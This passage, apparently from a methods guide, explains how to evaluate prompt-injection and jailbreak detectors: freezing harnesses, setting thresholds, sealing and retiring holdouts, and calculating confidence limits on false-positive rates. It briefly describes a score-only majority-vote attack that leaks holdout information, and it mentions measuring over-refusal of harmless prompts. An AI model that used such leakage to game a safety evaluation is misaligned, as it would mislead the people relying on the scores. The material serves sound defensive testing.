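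The choice of harness can also change which rows are scored. The internal harness scored 813 replies from Aegis-2.0 and the comparison harness scored 852, and the counts differed only for benign replies. The evaluator should therefore save the list of scored rows too.

The code that prepares test prompts needs freezing for the same reason. In one test, Oblakov and colleagues disguised Russian text as if someone had typed it with the wrong keyboard layout. An early version of the training code changed some letters differently from the test code, and the detector missed 67.5% of the harmful requests disguised this way. After they made the two match and rebalanced the training data, it missed 12.5%, and both changes may have contributed.

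An evaluator can check that the harness and detector haven't changed by rescoring previously scored data in the same run as the holdout. When Oblakov and colleagues ran their final test, they also rescored their three development sets, and all 18 summary scores matched the earlier ones to ten decimal places. An unnoticed change to the detector or the internal harness is therefore very unlikely.

### Setting the threshold

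*Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (Akinrele and Gowda, 2026) cites earlier work showing that neural networks tend to be overconfident, so their scores can't be read as probabilities. Many developers still leave the threshold at 0.5, as if the score were the probability of an attack. In the paper's own comparison of detectors, performance was sensitive to the choice of threshold.

The best threshold can also vary greatly between datasets. When Fomin tested a probe on datasets left out of its training, the threshold that gave the highest F1 ranged from 0.01 on BIPIA and Deepset to 0.73 on jayavibhav. On BIPIA, F1 was 17 points lower at a threshold of 0.5 than at 0.01. Across all the datasets together, the best threshold was 0.01, which gave an F1 of 0.848, compared with 0.793 at 0.5.

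These thresholds are not suitable for a product because finding them required the test labels. The F1 of 0.848 is therefore inflated. F1 also favors low thresholds on datasets that are mostly attacks, such as BIPIA, where flagging everything would give an F1 of about 0.98.

If a detector has to stay below a certain FPR, a better method is to set its threshold using benign prompts that were not used in training and are not in the holdout. The developer scores these prompts with the finished detector, sorts the scores and sets the threshold so that the target share of scores is above it. For a target of 5% with 100 prompts, five scores should be above the threshold.

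The resulting threshold depends on which prompts happen to be in the sample. If developers repeated the procedure many times with fresh samples, the true FPR would fall within the following ranges 95% of the time:

| Benign prompts used to set the threshold | Target of 5% | Target of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.2–11.3% | 0.24–5.4% |
| 1,000 | 3.8–6.5% | 0.55–1.8% |
| 10,000 | 4.6–5.4% | 0.82–1.2% |

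The calculation assumes that no two scores are equal and that later prompts come from the same source as the sample. Prompts from a different source could produce a much larger error.

A detector can miss its target FPR on new prompts. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained probes to recognise harmful prompts from an LLM's activations. They then fine-tuned the LLM on harmful examples and used 100 benign prompts to reset the probes' thresholds to a 5% FPR. On 200 other benign prompts, the FPR ranged from 4.0% to 9.0% across twelve combinations of probe and fine-tuned model. Sampling error alone could explain this spread. All twelve combinations used the same test prompts, so they are not independent trials.

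A developer who must keep the false positive rate below 5% can set a higher threshold. To be 95% confident that the true rate is at most 5%, the developer can allow at most one of 100 benign prompts, or 38 of 1,000, to score above the threshold. A larger sample therefore allows a lower threshold, which catches more attacks.

Raising the threshold can considerably reduce detection. Raising Fomin's threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 reduced the FPR from 6.8% to 3.7%, but detection of indirect injections fell from 66.7% to 53.1%. Corll tested the Mirror detector on 2,386 hard benign documents, such as security papers that quote attacks, and a higher threshold reduced the FPR from 51.9% to 12.3%. Corll does not give the detection rate at that threshold, so readers cannot judge the trade-off.

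Tuning the threshold is not always worthwhile. Oblakov and colleagues found that the best single threshold across their three development sets was 0.532, which changed their average score by less than 0.001 compared with 0.5.

The manifest should give the threshold in full. Jacob and colleagues used a threshold of 0.99988 for PromptGuard. If a settings file rounded that to two decimal places, it would store 1.00, and the detector would flag nothing.

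### Hosted models and numerical variation

Many companies rent access to a detector that runs on the provider's servers. The customer cannot hash the detector's weights, and the provider may update the model without changing its name. The customer can still hash its own code, template and settings, and should use a dated version of the model if the provider offers one. The log should include the time of each request, any version identifier the provider returns, and the raw response.

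The evaluator can also send a fixed set of non-secret prompts immediately before and after the holdout and compare the verdicts. If an update changed 1% of verdicts at random, 300 such prompts would reveal it about 95% of the time. Prompts with scores near the threshold are the most useful, because a small update is more likely to change their verdicts. If any verdicts change, the evaluator knows only that something was different, and has to report the result as that of a service on a particular date. Matching verdicts are evidence that the service stayed the same, but much weaker evidence than a matching checksum.

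Even identical weights can give slightly different scores on two machines. Computers round the result of each calculation, so the order of the calculations can affect the final result. In standard double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Different graphics processors, libraries and batch sizes can change the order of a model's additions.

These differences change a verdict only when the score is close to the threshold, but they can add up over thousands of prompts. Oblakov and colleagues measured HiveTraceGuard-Pro's detection rate on about 10,000 S-Eval attacks as 80.2% in one serving set-up and 80.6% in another, a difference of about 40 attacks.

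The evaluator should declare in advance which machine's result is official, then run the development set on that machine and a second one. The number of verdicts that differ between the two machines shows how much variation to expect. Saving the raw scores lets readers see how many holdout prompts were close to the threshold.

### Fixing the analysis in advance

A frozen detector can still produce different headline results, depending on how the evaluator analyses its verdicts. On the disguised requests in their robustness test, Oblakov and colleagues report an F1 of 0.852 for detecting harmful prompts, but 0.866 when they average it with the F1 for benign prompts. Both figures are legitimate, but a team that chooses between them after the test can pick the higher one.

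Deciding which results to exclude leaves even more room for choice. Corll tested the Mirror detector and PromptGuard 2 on paraphrased prompts from JailbreakBench, and each caught only about 21%. A later inspection showed that these were plain harmful requests with no injection in them, so Corll stopped treating the result as a test of injection detection. The reason is sound, since Mirror was never meant to catch such requests. But nobody checked the labels until the low scores were known, and readers cannot tell whether a high score would have prompted the same inspection.

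Repeating a test until the result looks good can also give a misleading result. A detector with a true FPR of 3% has about a 5% chance of flagging none of 100 benign prompts. If the evaluator can draw up to five fresh sets of 100 and report the best result, the chance of reporting no false positives rises to about 22%.

The analysis plan should therefore settle the following before anyone opens the holdout:

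- the main measures, usually the detection rate and FPR at the frozen threshold, and the method for calculating their uncertainty;
- any subgroups, such as languages or types of attack, that will get their own results;
- the rules for excluding prompts and correcting labels, applied by someone who has not seen the detector's verdicts;
- the number of prompts and runs, with no additions after the first result;
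- the faults that justify a rerun, such as a crash, but not a disappointing score.

The plan should also specify which training run will be tested, since runs that differ only in their random seed can score differently. Oblakov and colleagues released the first run of their final recipe and trained two more later to measure the variation. The released model's F1 on disguised requests was 0.852, and the average for all three runs was 0.844. The released model's higher score is not a result of picking the best run, because they did not choose it from the three.

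In the invented manifest, the plan is one of the hashed files, so the deposited digest covers it. But a team that has deposited only a digest can withhold the plan if the results are disappointing. Registering the plan's full text publicly prevents this and lets outsiders see which planned results are missing. If the team later finds a good reason to depart from the plan, it can publish both the planned and revised results and explain the change.

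## Sealing the holdout and opening it once

A test is unfair if the developers have already learned something about the holdout, even if the detector is frozen and the plan is registered. Sealing the holdout is meant to prevent this, but outsiders can trust some seals much more easily than others.

### Degrees of sealing

| Arrangement | What readers have to trust | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
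| The team keeps the file and agrees not to open it | Everyone with access to the file | Someone reads a few prompts to fix a bug, or a script sweeps the whole folder into training |
| The team keeps an encrypted file, and a log records each use of the key | The keyholder, the log and the deletion of unencrypted copies | An old copy survives in a backup, or someone copies the text during a logged use |
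| Another party holds the set and runs the detector | That party's staff and computers | The party passes on examples of errors, or the detector sends prompts back to its developers |
| A server runs each submitted detector and returns only a score | The server's operator and its limit on submissions | Developers submit many versions and learn from the scores |

An agreement not to open the holdout is easy to make and may be enough for a team's own decisions, but outsiders can't check whether the team kept it. Encryption mainly prevents accidents, because a training script can't read an encrypted file without the key. Someone outside the development team should hold the key. If the log shows that anyone used the key before the freeze, the seal was broken. A log that shows no early use is weaker evidence, because it doesn't cover copies made before encryption.

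When another party holds the test set, it can run the test on a machine with no network connection if the developers hand over the detector's weights. If the developers offer only a hosted service, the first run sends every test prompt to their servers and breaks the seal.

A score-only server should also keep the prompts secret. Kaggle, which hosts machine learning competitions, typically publishes the test inputs and withholds only the labels, as Blum and Hardt (2015) explain in *The Ladder*. Withholding only the labels would not work for a safety classifier, because developers could read the prompts and label most of them by hand.

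### Prompts sent to hosted models

The same exposure occurs whenever an evaluator tests a model that runs on its provider's servers. ARC Prize, a nonprofit that runs the ARC-AGI series of abstract puzzles, has a "semi-private" set for such tests. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the semi-private set for ARC-AGI-2 has 120 tasks. They carry some risk of leakage because commercial services have received them. Another 120 tasks are fully private. The 2025 competition used the semi-private set for the public standings and the private set to determine the winners. ARC Prize allowed no internet access during the private test, which ruled out hosted models.

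ARC Prize requires providers to agree not to retain data, and releases a new version of the benchmark about once a year. It also compares scores on the semi-private and public tasks. Models are more likely to overfit the public tasks, so a narrowing gap could mean that the semi-private tasks have leaked too.

This comparison can miss a leak. Three leaked tasks out of 120 could raise a score by at most 2.5 points, and ARC Prize accepts differences of up to 3 points on ARC-AGI-2 as good agreement. The gap also has little room to change when scores are near the maximum. In July 2026, ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported semi-private scores of 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2. On ARC-AGI-3, the semi-private tasks are easier than the public ones, so a leak would widen the gap instead of narrowing it.

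Data retention agreements also depend on the provider's policy. Anthropic retains all prompts and replies for its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for 30 days, and Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* notes that this requirement overrides existing zero-retention agreements. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 under this requirement. Retained prompts don't necessarily end up in training data, but the evaluator can no longer rely on a zero-retention agreement to ensure that the provider has deleted them.

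A safety team can expose its holdout before the test begins by asking a hosted LLM to label the prompts, translate them or search them for near-duplicates. Providers may store flagged requests to investigate misuse, and a holdout full of attacks is likely to be flagged. The team should use a model on its own machines for this work.

### Why repeated tests spoil a holdout

Developers can overfit a holdout even if they never see a row of it. A detector with a true FPR of 2% has a 13% chance (0.98^100) of flagging none of 100 benign prompts. If a team tests ten variants that all have this FPR and make their errors independently, the chance that at least one shows no false positives is 1 − (1 − 0.133)^10, or 76%. The team could truthfully report that this variant had no false positives on a sealed test, but it would flag 2% of new benign prompts.

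Real variants share most of their training data and often their base model, so they tend to flag the same prompts, which makes the effect smaller. If all ten variants flag the same prompts, testing ten is no more likely to produce a lucky zero than testing one. The next table shows intermediate cases, assuming that the errors the variants do not share are independent.

| Share of each variant's false positives common to all ten | Chance that at least one variant shows zero |
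|---|---|
| None | 76% |
| Half | 36% |
| Three quarters | 22% |
| All | 13% |

Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, measured this similarity in 66 image classifiers tested on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, compared with 62% if their errors had been independent. They calculated that this similarity allows about four times as many models to be tested on the same images with the same statistical guarantee. It may also help explain why earlier studies that built new test sets for ImageNet found little overfitting, despite years of repeated use of the original test set.

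ImageNet's test set was also far larger than most sets of benign prompts. Even by the standard calculation, which ignores similarity between models, 50,000 images are enough to test about 257,000 models before the chance that any score is off by more than one percentage point reaches 5%. With 100 benign prompts, the measured FPR of a single detector whose true FPR is 2% has a 27% chance of being off by more than one point.

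The damage can be greater when developers use each score to choose what to test next. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) simulated this with random labels, so no classifier could be more than 50% accurate on new data. The simulated analyst had 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples, each with 10,000 input variables. The analyst kept variables that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, then combined 500 of them into a classifier that was over 63% accurate on the holdout.

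Blum and Hardt describe an attack that needs only scores. The attacker submits random answers many times, keeps the submissions that are right at least half the time, and takes their majority vote. These submissions are slightly better than chance on this test set, and the vote combines their small advantages.

A developer could carry out this attack on a sealed server by submitting detectors that flag or pass each prompt according to one bit of its hash, with a different salt for each submission. On the 500 prompts in the invented holdout, the vote would be about 60% accurate after 100 submissions and 71% after 500, but only 50% accurate on new prompts. Few developers would do this deliberately, but ordinary tuning can have a similar effect because some changes raise the score by chance.

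### Thresholdout

Dwork and colleagues proposed a way to reuse a holdout while limiting what each answer reveals. In their method, Thresholdout, a program stands between the developers and the holdout. The evaluator gives it a tolerance, such as 4 percentage points, and a budget for the number of times it may reveal a holdout result. For each detector, the program then does the following:

1. It calculates the rate of interest, such as the FPR, on the training set and on the holdout.
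2. If the two rates differ by less than the tolerance, it returns the training-set rate. The developers learn only that the holdout roughly agrees.
3. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout rate with some random noise added, and reduces the budget by one.
4. Once the budget is used up, it stops answering.

The program also adds noise to the tolerance, so no single holdout item has much influence on an answer. A safety team could use its development set instead of the training set, because the guarantee does not depend on where the first estimate comes from.

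Until the budget runs out, every answer is probably within a chosen margin of the true rate, even if the developers base each detector on earlier answers. This guarantee requires a large holdout of independent draws from the population of interest. The number of detectors can then grow exponentially with the size of the holdout, provided only a limited number of them overfit the training set.

Thresholdout's guarantee is useless for small holdout sets. To test ten detectors with a margin of 5 points, 95% confidence and a budget of one, a team would need about 4.1 million holdout prompts, using the constants in the paper's main theorem. Ten separate holdouts would give the same assurance with about 12,000 prompts in total, by a standard bound. Thresholdout would need fewer prompts than separate holdouts only if the team tested more than about 3,000 detectors.

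The method can work with less data than the theorem requires. In the experiment with random labels by Dwork and colleagues, Thresholdout prevented the overfitting with 10,000 holdout examples and a tolerance of 4 points. But with that tolerance, the program could report an FPR of zero from the development set when the holdout rate was 3%. A tolerance of 4 points is too coarse for a team that needs to know whether the FPR is below 1%.

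### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for competition leaderboards, where only the best score matters. The Ladder stores the best score so far and releases a new one only if it is better by a set margin. Otherwise, it repeats the old score, so the developer can't learn from small changes in the score.

The Ladder guarantees that the leaderboard score is probably close to the true performance of the best detector submitted so far, but it doesn't guarantee an accurate score for every detector. The worst-case error shrinks slowly, roughly with the cube root of the number of test prompts. For ten submissions at 95% confidence, the error is at most about 14 percentage points with 10,000 prompts and about 65 points with 100.

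A second version sets the margin automatically. It releases a score if the improvement is larger than one standard error of the difference between the new detector and the previous best. On 100 benign prompts, it would withhold an improvement from two false positives to one. If the next variant had no false positives, the Ladder would release that score, although the improvement could easily be luck. Blum and Hardt call this test a heuristic because it does not correct for the number of submissions.

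They tested this version on 1,785 submissions to a real Kaggle competition, and the rankings hardly changed. Little overfitting had occurred in that competition, so the result mainly shows that the Ladder does not distort rankings that are already reliable. In a simulation of the majority-vote attack with 4,000 labels, the Ladder's error stayed small while the ordinary leaderboard's error grew quickly.

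Developers can weaken the protection by using several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) found that the number of test items needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. The operator therefore has to verify who is submitting.

Blum and Hardt also prove that every scoring method has a minimum error, which depends on the number of submissions and the size of the test set. Thresholdout and the Ladder can limit the extra error from reuse, but neither can add the information a small set lacks. A team with a few hundred benign prompts is better off using them only once.

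### Two single-use tests

Oblakov and colleagues used three development sets to decide which changes to HiveTraceGuard-Pro to keep, and did not record how often they consulted these sets. They therefore reserved a fourth set before development began and tested the finished detector on it once. The fourth set has 156 Russian dialogues, each with a request and a reply.

All 156 requests are attacks, mostly jailbreaks. The detector caught 142 of them (91%), including all 22 prompt injections. Because none of the requests are benign, the test cannot measure a false positive rate for them, and a detector that flagged everything would have scored 100%. Oblakov and colleagues acknowledge this and do not claim that the detector handles requests better than it did on the development sets.

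The reserved replies include both classes, and the detector did poorly on the safe ones. It flagged 40 of 71 (56%), compared with 4% and 19% on two development sets, so the low false positive rate on those sets does not hold for this kind of reply. The reserved replies continue role-plays that began with a jailbreak and may be harder to classify, so the difference does not measure overfitting to the development sets. Oblakov and colleagues published the result without changing the detector.

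In *Blind, Not Weak*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) made all their design decisions using 100 harmful requests from HarmBench. They then repeated the whole experiment on 100 others that they had not used for those decisions, keeping every threshold and setting the same. Because both sets came from the same source, a large drop in performance would have pointed to overfitting more clearly than in the HiveTraceGuard-Pro test.

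Zhang and colleagues compared 32 results between the two sets. Two differed at the usual 5% significance level, about as many as chance would produce, and neither remained significant after correction for the number of comparisons. But with 100 requests on each side, a rate near 50% would have to change by more than 20 points to be significant after that correction. The replication is good evidence against severe overfitting, but it could easily have missed a change of 5 or 10 points in a single result. Zhang and colleagues also point out that it does not show that the numbers would hold on another benchmark.

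Neither study describes an outside party holding the test items, so readers have to trust that the researchers left them alone.

### When something goes wrong after opening

Wrong labels can survive even in guarded sets. Epoch AI, a research organisation, keeps most of the problems in its mathematics benchmark FrontierMath unpublished, yet some of them contained errors. Restricting access keeps answers out of training data, but it also leaves fewer people to notice mistakes. Several people outside the development team should therefore check a holdout's labels before the test.

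If someone finds a wrong label after the holdout is opened, reviewers who have not seen the detector's verdicts should check every prompt, or at least a random sample. Checking only the detector's errors can only improve its score. The invented detector missed 40 of 400 attacks. If reviewers checked only those 40 and reclassified eight as benign, the detection rate would rise from 90% to 360 ÷ 392, or 91.8%. Some of the 360 flagged attacks might also be benign, and therefore false positives, but the reviewers would not have checked them. The evaluator should publish the scores under both the old and the corrected labels.

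A crash is less serious if nobody has seen any results. The evaluator can restart the same frozen detector, keep the verdicts already saved and record the interruption. If the repair requires changing the code, the evaluator should test it on development data, record a new manifest and explain the change before continuing. Once someone has seen a partial score, the evaluator should treat any change that could affect a verdict as the start of a new test. The report should also include runs that never finish. ARC Prize, for instance, states when it has left out a result because of repeated timeouts.

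If duplicates turn up late, the evaluator should publish the original score alongside a second score that excludes them, as Chen did. The evaluator should use a fixed cut-off to search for copies of every test prompt, whether or not the detector got it right. Retraining without the copies gives a cleaner detector, but testing it on the same holdout uses that holdout a second time, and the evaluator has to disclose this in the report.

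If a company requires an FPR below 5% and the detector's is 8% on the holdout, that result stands. The developers can reasonably read the false positives to fix the problem, but the holdout then becomes development data, so the next version needs a new sealed set. Without one, the company can report only that the new version does better on prompts its developers have studied.

### When to retire a test set

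An evaluator should stop using a set as a sealed holdout when any of the following happens:

- a developer has read its prompts or received results for individual prompts;
- the team has changed the detector in response to its score;
- a provider may have kept the prompts after a test;
- the number of tests has reached the limit set in advance;
- most detectors score so close to the maximum that the set no longer separates them;
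- the attacks or benign prompts no longer resemble what the detector will face.

A holdout can also become less informative without any leak if developers train on new examples of the same kind. The Decoder reports a suspicion that this happened with Claude Opus 5, which improved much more on ARC-AGI-3 than on Witness, a private benchmark of interactive puzzles. Witness's creator, Guanghan Ning, said the results fit training on similar puzzles, though his benchmark cannot show what Anthropic used. Training a safety classifier on more jailbreaks of a known type is legitimate, but its score is then weaker evidence of how well it handles new types. Testing it on a second sealed set from a different source can reveal whether it does worse on them.

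Teams should plan for replacement holdouts when they first collect the data. Dividing 1,000 benign prompts into ten sealed sets allows ten tests, but each gives only a rough estimate of the FPR, much less precise than a single test on all 1,000. A team that expects only a few releases could make two or three larger sets and use the development data for everything else.

When a new holdout replaces an old one, the evaluator should also run the previous frozen detector on it. Otherwise, nobody can tell whether a higher score comes from a better detector or an easier test. This problem arose when Corll changed holdouts between versions of Mirror. The retired set can still serve as development data, for example to check that a new version still catches the attacks the old one caught. Publishing the retired set, where licences and safety allow, lets outsiders check the labels behind the earlier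 results.

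## What a false-positive count on a small benign set can show

The hypothetical detector flagged none of its 100 benign prompts, but a detector with a true FPR of 1% or 2% could easily do the same. The evaluator therefore has to report both the count of zero and how high the true rate could be.

### The limit for a clean result

Suppose the evaluator draws *n* benign prompts independently from a large population, and a fixed detector flags a share *p* of that population. Under this binomial model, the chance of exactly *x* false positives is

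C(*n*, *x*) × *p*^*x* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *x*)

where C(*n*, *x*) is the number of ways to choose *x* prompts from *n*. For no false positives, this reduces to (1 − *p*)^*n*.

A higher true rate makes a clean result less likely. The one-sided 95% upper limit, *U*, is the rate at which the chance of a clean result falls to 5%:

(1 − *U*)^*n* = 0.05, so *U* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If a classifier flags none of 100 benign prompts, the one-sided 95% upper confidence limit on its false-positive rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/100), or 2.95%. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* derives the same formula for small medical studies in which no patient has a particular side effect.

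Taking logarithms of the formula gives *n* × ln(1 − *U*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *U*, ln(1 − *U*) is close to −*U*, so *U* is about 3/*n*. This approximation is called the rule of three. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, it first appeared in the medical literature in 1975, and drug regulators now require it for side effects that did not occur in trials.

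| Benign prompts, none flagged | Exact upper limit | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 6% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.1% |

The 95% means that if evaluators ran many such tests, at most 5% of them would produce a limit below the true rate. Mandap, Hipolito and colleagues (2026) point out in *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* that it does not mean this detector's false-positive rate has a 95% chance of being below 2.95%. They use the same formula for tools that detect AI-written text, where a false positive is an alert on a document written by a person.

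A false-positive count of zero can also come from a faulty test. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a trial that reports no side effects to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. Similarly, a safety classifier's test harness might fail to record flags. The invented detector's 360 flagged attacks rule this out if the attacks and benign prompts went through the same code.

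### How many benign prompts a claim needs

To support a claim that the FPR is below *p*, the evaluator needs at least ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − *p*) prompts without a false positive. If the detector may make one or two errors, the test has to be larger:

| False positives allowed | FPR below 5% | FPR below 1% | FPR below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 | 2,995 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 | 4,742 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 | 6,294 |

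These are the smallest tests that can support each claim, and a good detector will often fail them. A detector with a true FPR of 0.5% has only a 22% chance of producing no false positives on 299 prompts. For an 80% or so chance of showing that this detector's FPR is "below 1%", the evaluator would need about 1,950 prompts and could allow up to 12 false positives.

The evaluator must choose the size of the test before seeing any results. Suppose the plan is to pass a detector if it makes no errors on 299 prompts, but after one false positive the evaluator adds 174 more prompts to reach the 473 in the second row. A detector with a true FPR of exactly 1% would then pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%. Mandap and colleagues note that an evaluator who wants to decide during the test when to stop needs a different, sequential method.

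Putting a useful limit on the false-positive rate for a subgroup requires enough prompts from that subgroup. If the 100 benign prompts consisted of ten in each of ten languages, the upper limit on the false-positive rate for any one language would be 26%. The overall limit of 2.95% would still hold for that mix of languages, but the detector could be flagging a fifth of all benign prompts in one of them.

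### Intervals for non-zero counts

The Clopper–Pearson method extends the same reasoning to any count. For *x* false positives, the upper limit is the true rate at which the chance of *x* or fewer is 5%. With one false positive in 238 prompts, the equation is

(1 − *U*)^238 + 238 × *U* × (1 − *U*)^237 = 0.05

which gives *U* = 1.98%. A spreadsheet can calculate the limit with BETA.INV(0.95, *x* + 1, *n* − *x*).

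Fernández-Barrios, Pastor-López and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing False Alarm and Detection Rates in Quantum Machine Learning*, applied this method to published results for network intrusion detectors. One detector raised 12 false alarms on 6,000 harmless records, a rate of 0.20% with an upper limit of 0.32%. Another raised two on 442, a rate of 0.45% with an upper limit of 1.42%. The second result does not show whether the rate is above or below 1%. Fernández-Barrios and colleagues treat its upper limit as hypothetical because the detector's developers had made adjustments after looking at the test results.

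Many papers use the Wilson interval instead. It contains every true rate *p* for which the observed rate *p̂* is within *z* standard errors of *p*, with the standard error calculated from *p* and not from *p̂*. Its ends are

[*p̂* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

where *z* is 1.96 for a two-sided 95% interval, which allows a 2.5% error at each end. For zero false positives in 100 prompts, the interval runs from 0 to 3.7%. The two-sided Clopper–Pearson interval ends at 3.6%. A one-sided limit is lower than either because it allows the full 5% error at the upper end, so a report should state which kind it uses.

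Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one over Clopper–Pearson, which they consider too wide in practice. This is reasonable advice for accuracy scores, but a one-sided Wilson limit is too low when there are no false positives. For 0 in 100, the 95% limit is 2.6%. If the true rate were 2.7%, a sample of 100 would still contain no false positives 6.5% of the time, so the limit would be too low more often than the 5% that a 95% limit allows. The simulations behind their advice drew true rates evenly from 0 to 100%, so few were as low as the FPR of a usable detector. Clopper–Pearson is the safer choice for a claim that the FPR is below some maximum.

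The Bayesian method does give a probability for the true rate, but the evaluator must assume how likely each rate was before the test. If every rate from 0 to 100% was equally likely, 0 false positives in 100 gives a 95% probability that the FPR is below 2.92%, which is almost the same as the exact limit. Few people would make that assumption, though, because it treats an FPR of 80% as being as likely as one of 1%.

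### Why the bootstrap fails at zero

To calculate a bootstrap interval, a program repeatedly draws *n* results at random, with replacement, from the *n* observed results and records how much the rate varies across these resamples. If all 100 observed results are "not flagged", every resample has a rate of zero, so the interval runs from 0% to 0%.

The common normal approximation, *p̂* ± 1.96 × √(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n*), has the same fault, because the square root is zero when *p̂* is zero. Both methods would give a zero-width interval, implying complete certainty, even for a test of three prompts with no false positives.

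With a true FPR of 1%, 37% of tests on 100 benign prompts produce no false positives. In those tests, normal-approximation and bootstrap intervals both exclude the true rate, so a nominal 95% interval from either method contains it at most 63% of the time. Bowyer and colleagues found a much smaller shortfall for the normal approximation at 100 items, with 92.5% of intervals containing the true value, but most of their simulated rates were far from zero. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, also warns against bootstrap intervals after simulating evaluations with fewer than 100 items.

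### Two published comparisons

The next table gives one-sided 95% Clopper–Pearson limits for counts from two papers on guardrails. OR-Bench is a set of harmless prompts that tend to provoke refusals. The "both sets" row adds 805 ordinary instructions from AlpacaEval.

| Detector and benign set | False positives | Observed FPR | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| COGNIT-Guard, main test | 1 of 238 | 0.42% | 1.98% |
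| COGNIT-Guard, live test | 0 of 48 | 0% | 6.1% |
| JBShield, OR-Bench | 0 of 1,000 | 0% | 0.30% |
| JBShield, both sets | 1 of 1,805 | 0.06% | 0.26% |
| GradSafe, OR-Bench | 2 of 1,000 | 0.20% | 0.63% |
| Llama Guard, OR-Bench | 22 of 1,000 | 2.2% | 3.1% |

Chen tested the guardrail COGNIT-Guard on Chinese legal and compliance questions and reports a false-positive rate of 0.42%. Chen also gives the raw count and a two-sided Wilson interval of 0.07% to 2.34%, so the true rate could be several times the reported rate.

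The live test's headline result, "0.00% FPR", is much weaker evidence. In that test, a small classifier decided the cases it was confident about and sent the rest to a larger model. Chen also ran an offline version on the main test set with the same confidence cut-off of 0.70, and its FPR was 2.52% (six of 238 benign prompts). If that is the true rate, a test with 48 benign prompts, like the live one, would produce no false positives 29% of the time. The two results are therefore compatible, and the one based on 238 prompts is more informative.

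At a cut-off of 0.80, the offline version had no false positives on the 238 prompts, which would give a limit of 1.25%. But Chen appears to have chosen this cut-off after comparing several on the test set. The formula holds only if the evaluator fixed the detector beforehand, so the limit does not apply.

The other four rows come from *HE-Guardrail*, which describes a way to run guardrails on encrypted prompts. JBShield's upper limit on the false-positive rate was smaller with one false positive in 1,805 prompts than with none in 1,000, because the larger sample more than offset the extra error. The encrypted guardrails made the same decision as the ordinary versions on 99.7% of all prompts tested. The 0.3% on which they differed is as large as JBShield's limit on OR-Bench, so that limit may not hold for the ordinary version.

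Despite its low limit, JBShield let through the most attacks of the three guardrails. Averaged over six kinds of attack, it let through 77.0%, compared with 62.3% for GradSafe and 38.7% for Llama Guard. *HE-Guardrail* attributes the low FPRs of JBShield and GradSafe to more permissive detection rules, and a detector that flagged nothing would also have had no false positives. The main model's own refusals stopped most of the attacks that got past the guardrails. On average, attacks succeeded 11.0% of the time with no guardrail, 11.0% with JBShield and 7.1% with Llama Guard.

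### How strongly a clean result counts

An upper limit shows which rates a clean result makes implausible, but not how much the result should change someone's mind. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) examines this question for tests that send harmful prompts to a model and count the harmful outputs. Kaur compares two possible rates, such as 1% and 0.5%, by dividing the probability of a clean result at the higher rate by its probability at the lower rate. The further this ratio is below 1, the more strongly a clean result favours the lower rate.

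Seeing no harmful outputs on AdvBench's 520 prompts is strong evidence about rates near 1% but very weak evidence about rates near 0.1%. If the true rate of harmful outputs is 1%, the chance of seeing none is 0.54%. If the true rate is 0.5%, the chance is 7.4%, so a clean result favours the lower rate by a factor of about 14. If the two rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the chances are 59% and 77%, and the factor is only 1.3.

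Kaur also compares a clean result with a single harmful output. On a logarithmic scale, the clean result provides 1.4 times as much evidence at the higher pair of rates, while the single harmful output provides 1.7 times as much at the lower pair. The first finding is less surprising than it sounds, because a model with a 1% rate would produce about five harmful outputs in 520 prompts, so seeing only one is also evidence for the lower rate.

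The same calculation applies to false positives, with "the detector flagged a benign prompt" in place of "the model produced a harmful output." It requires only independent trials, a yes-or-no outcome and a fixed scoring rule. XSTest, one of the eight test suites in Kaur's audit, measures this kind of error by using 250 safe prompts to find out how often a model refuses harmless requests. A system with a true error rate of 1% would have an 8.1% chance of making no errors on 250 prompts, and one with a rate of 0.1% would have a 77.9% chance.

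For the invented detector, 100 clean results are 13 times as likely with an FPR of 2.5% as with 5%, but only 1.7 times as likely with 0.5% as with 1%. Someone who considered 0.5% and 1% equally likely before the test should still give the 1% rate a 38% chance.

Kaur ties the strength of evidence required to how bad a mistake would be. Suppose a company considers an FPR of 1% unacceptable and 0.5% acceptable, and thinks the two rates equally likely. If launching the unacceptable detector would be ten times as bad as needlessly delaying the acceptable one, the company needs evidence that favors 0.5% over 1% by a factor of ten, which takes 458 clean results. If it would be 100 times as bad, the company needs 915.

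The calculation suits false positives better than harmful outputs. An attacker looks for inputs on which a model fails, so the average failure rate on a test set can greatly understate the danger. Ordinary users are not trying to trigger false positives, and a company wants to know the average rate on those users' prompts. Kaur also shows that no test of feasible size can give good evidence about harms as rare as one in a million. Few products need an FPR that low, and benign prompts are usually easier to collect than realistic attacks.

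### When 100 prompts count as fewer

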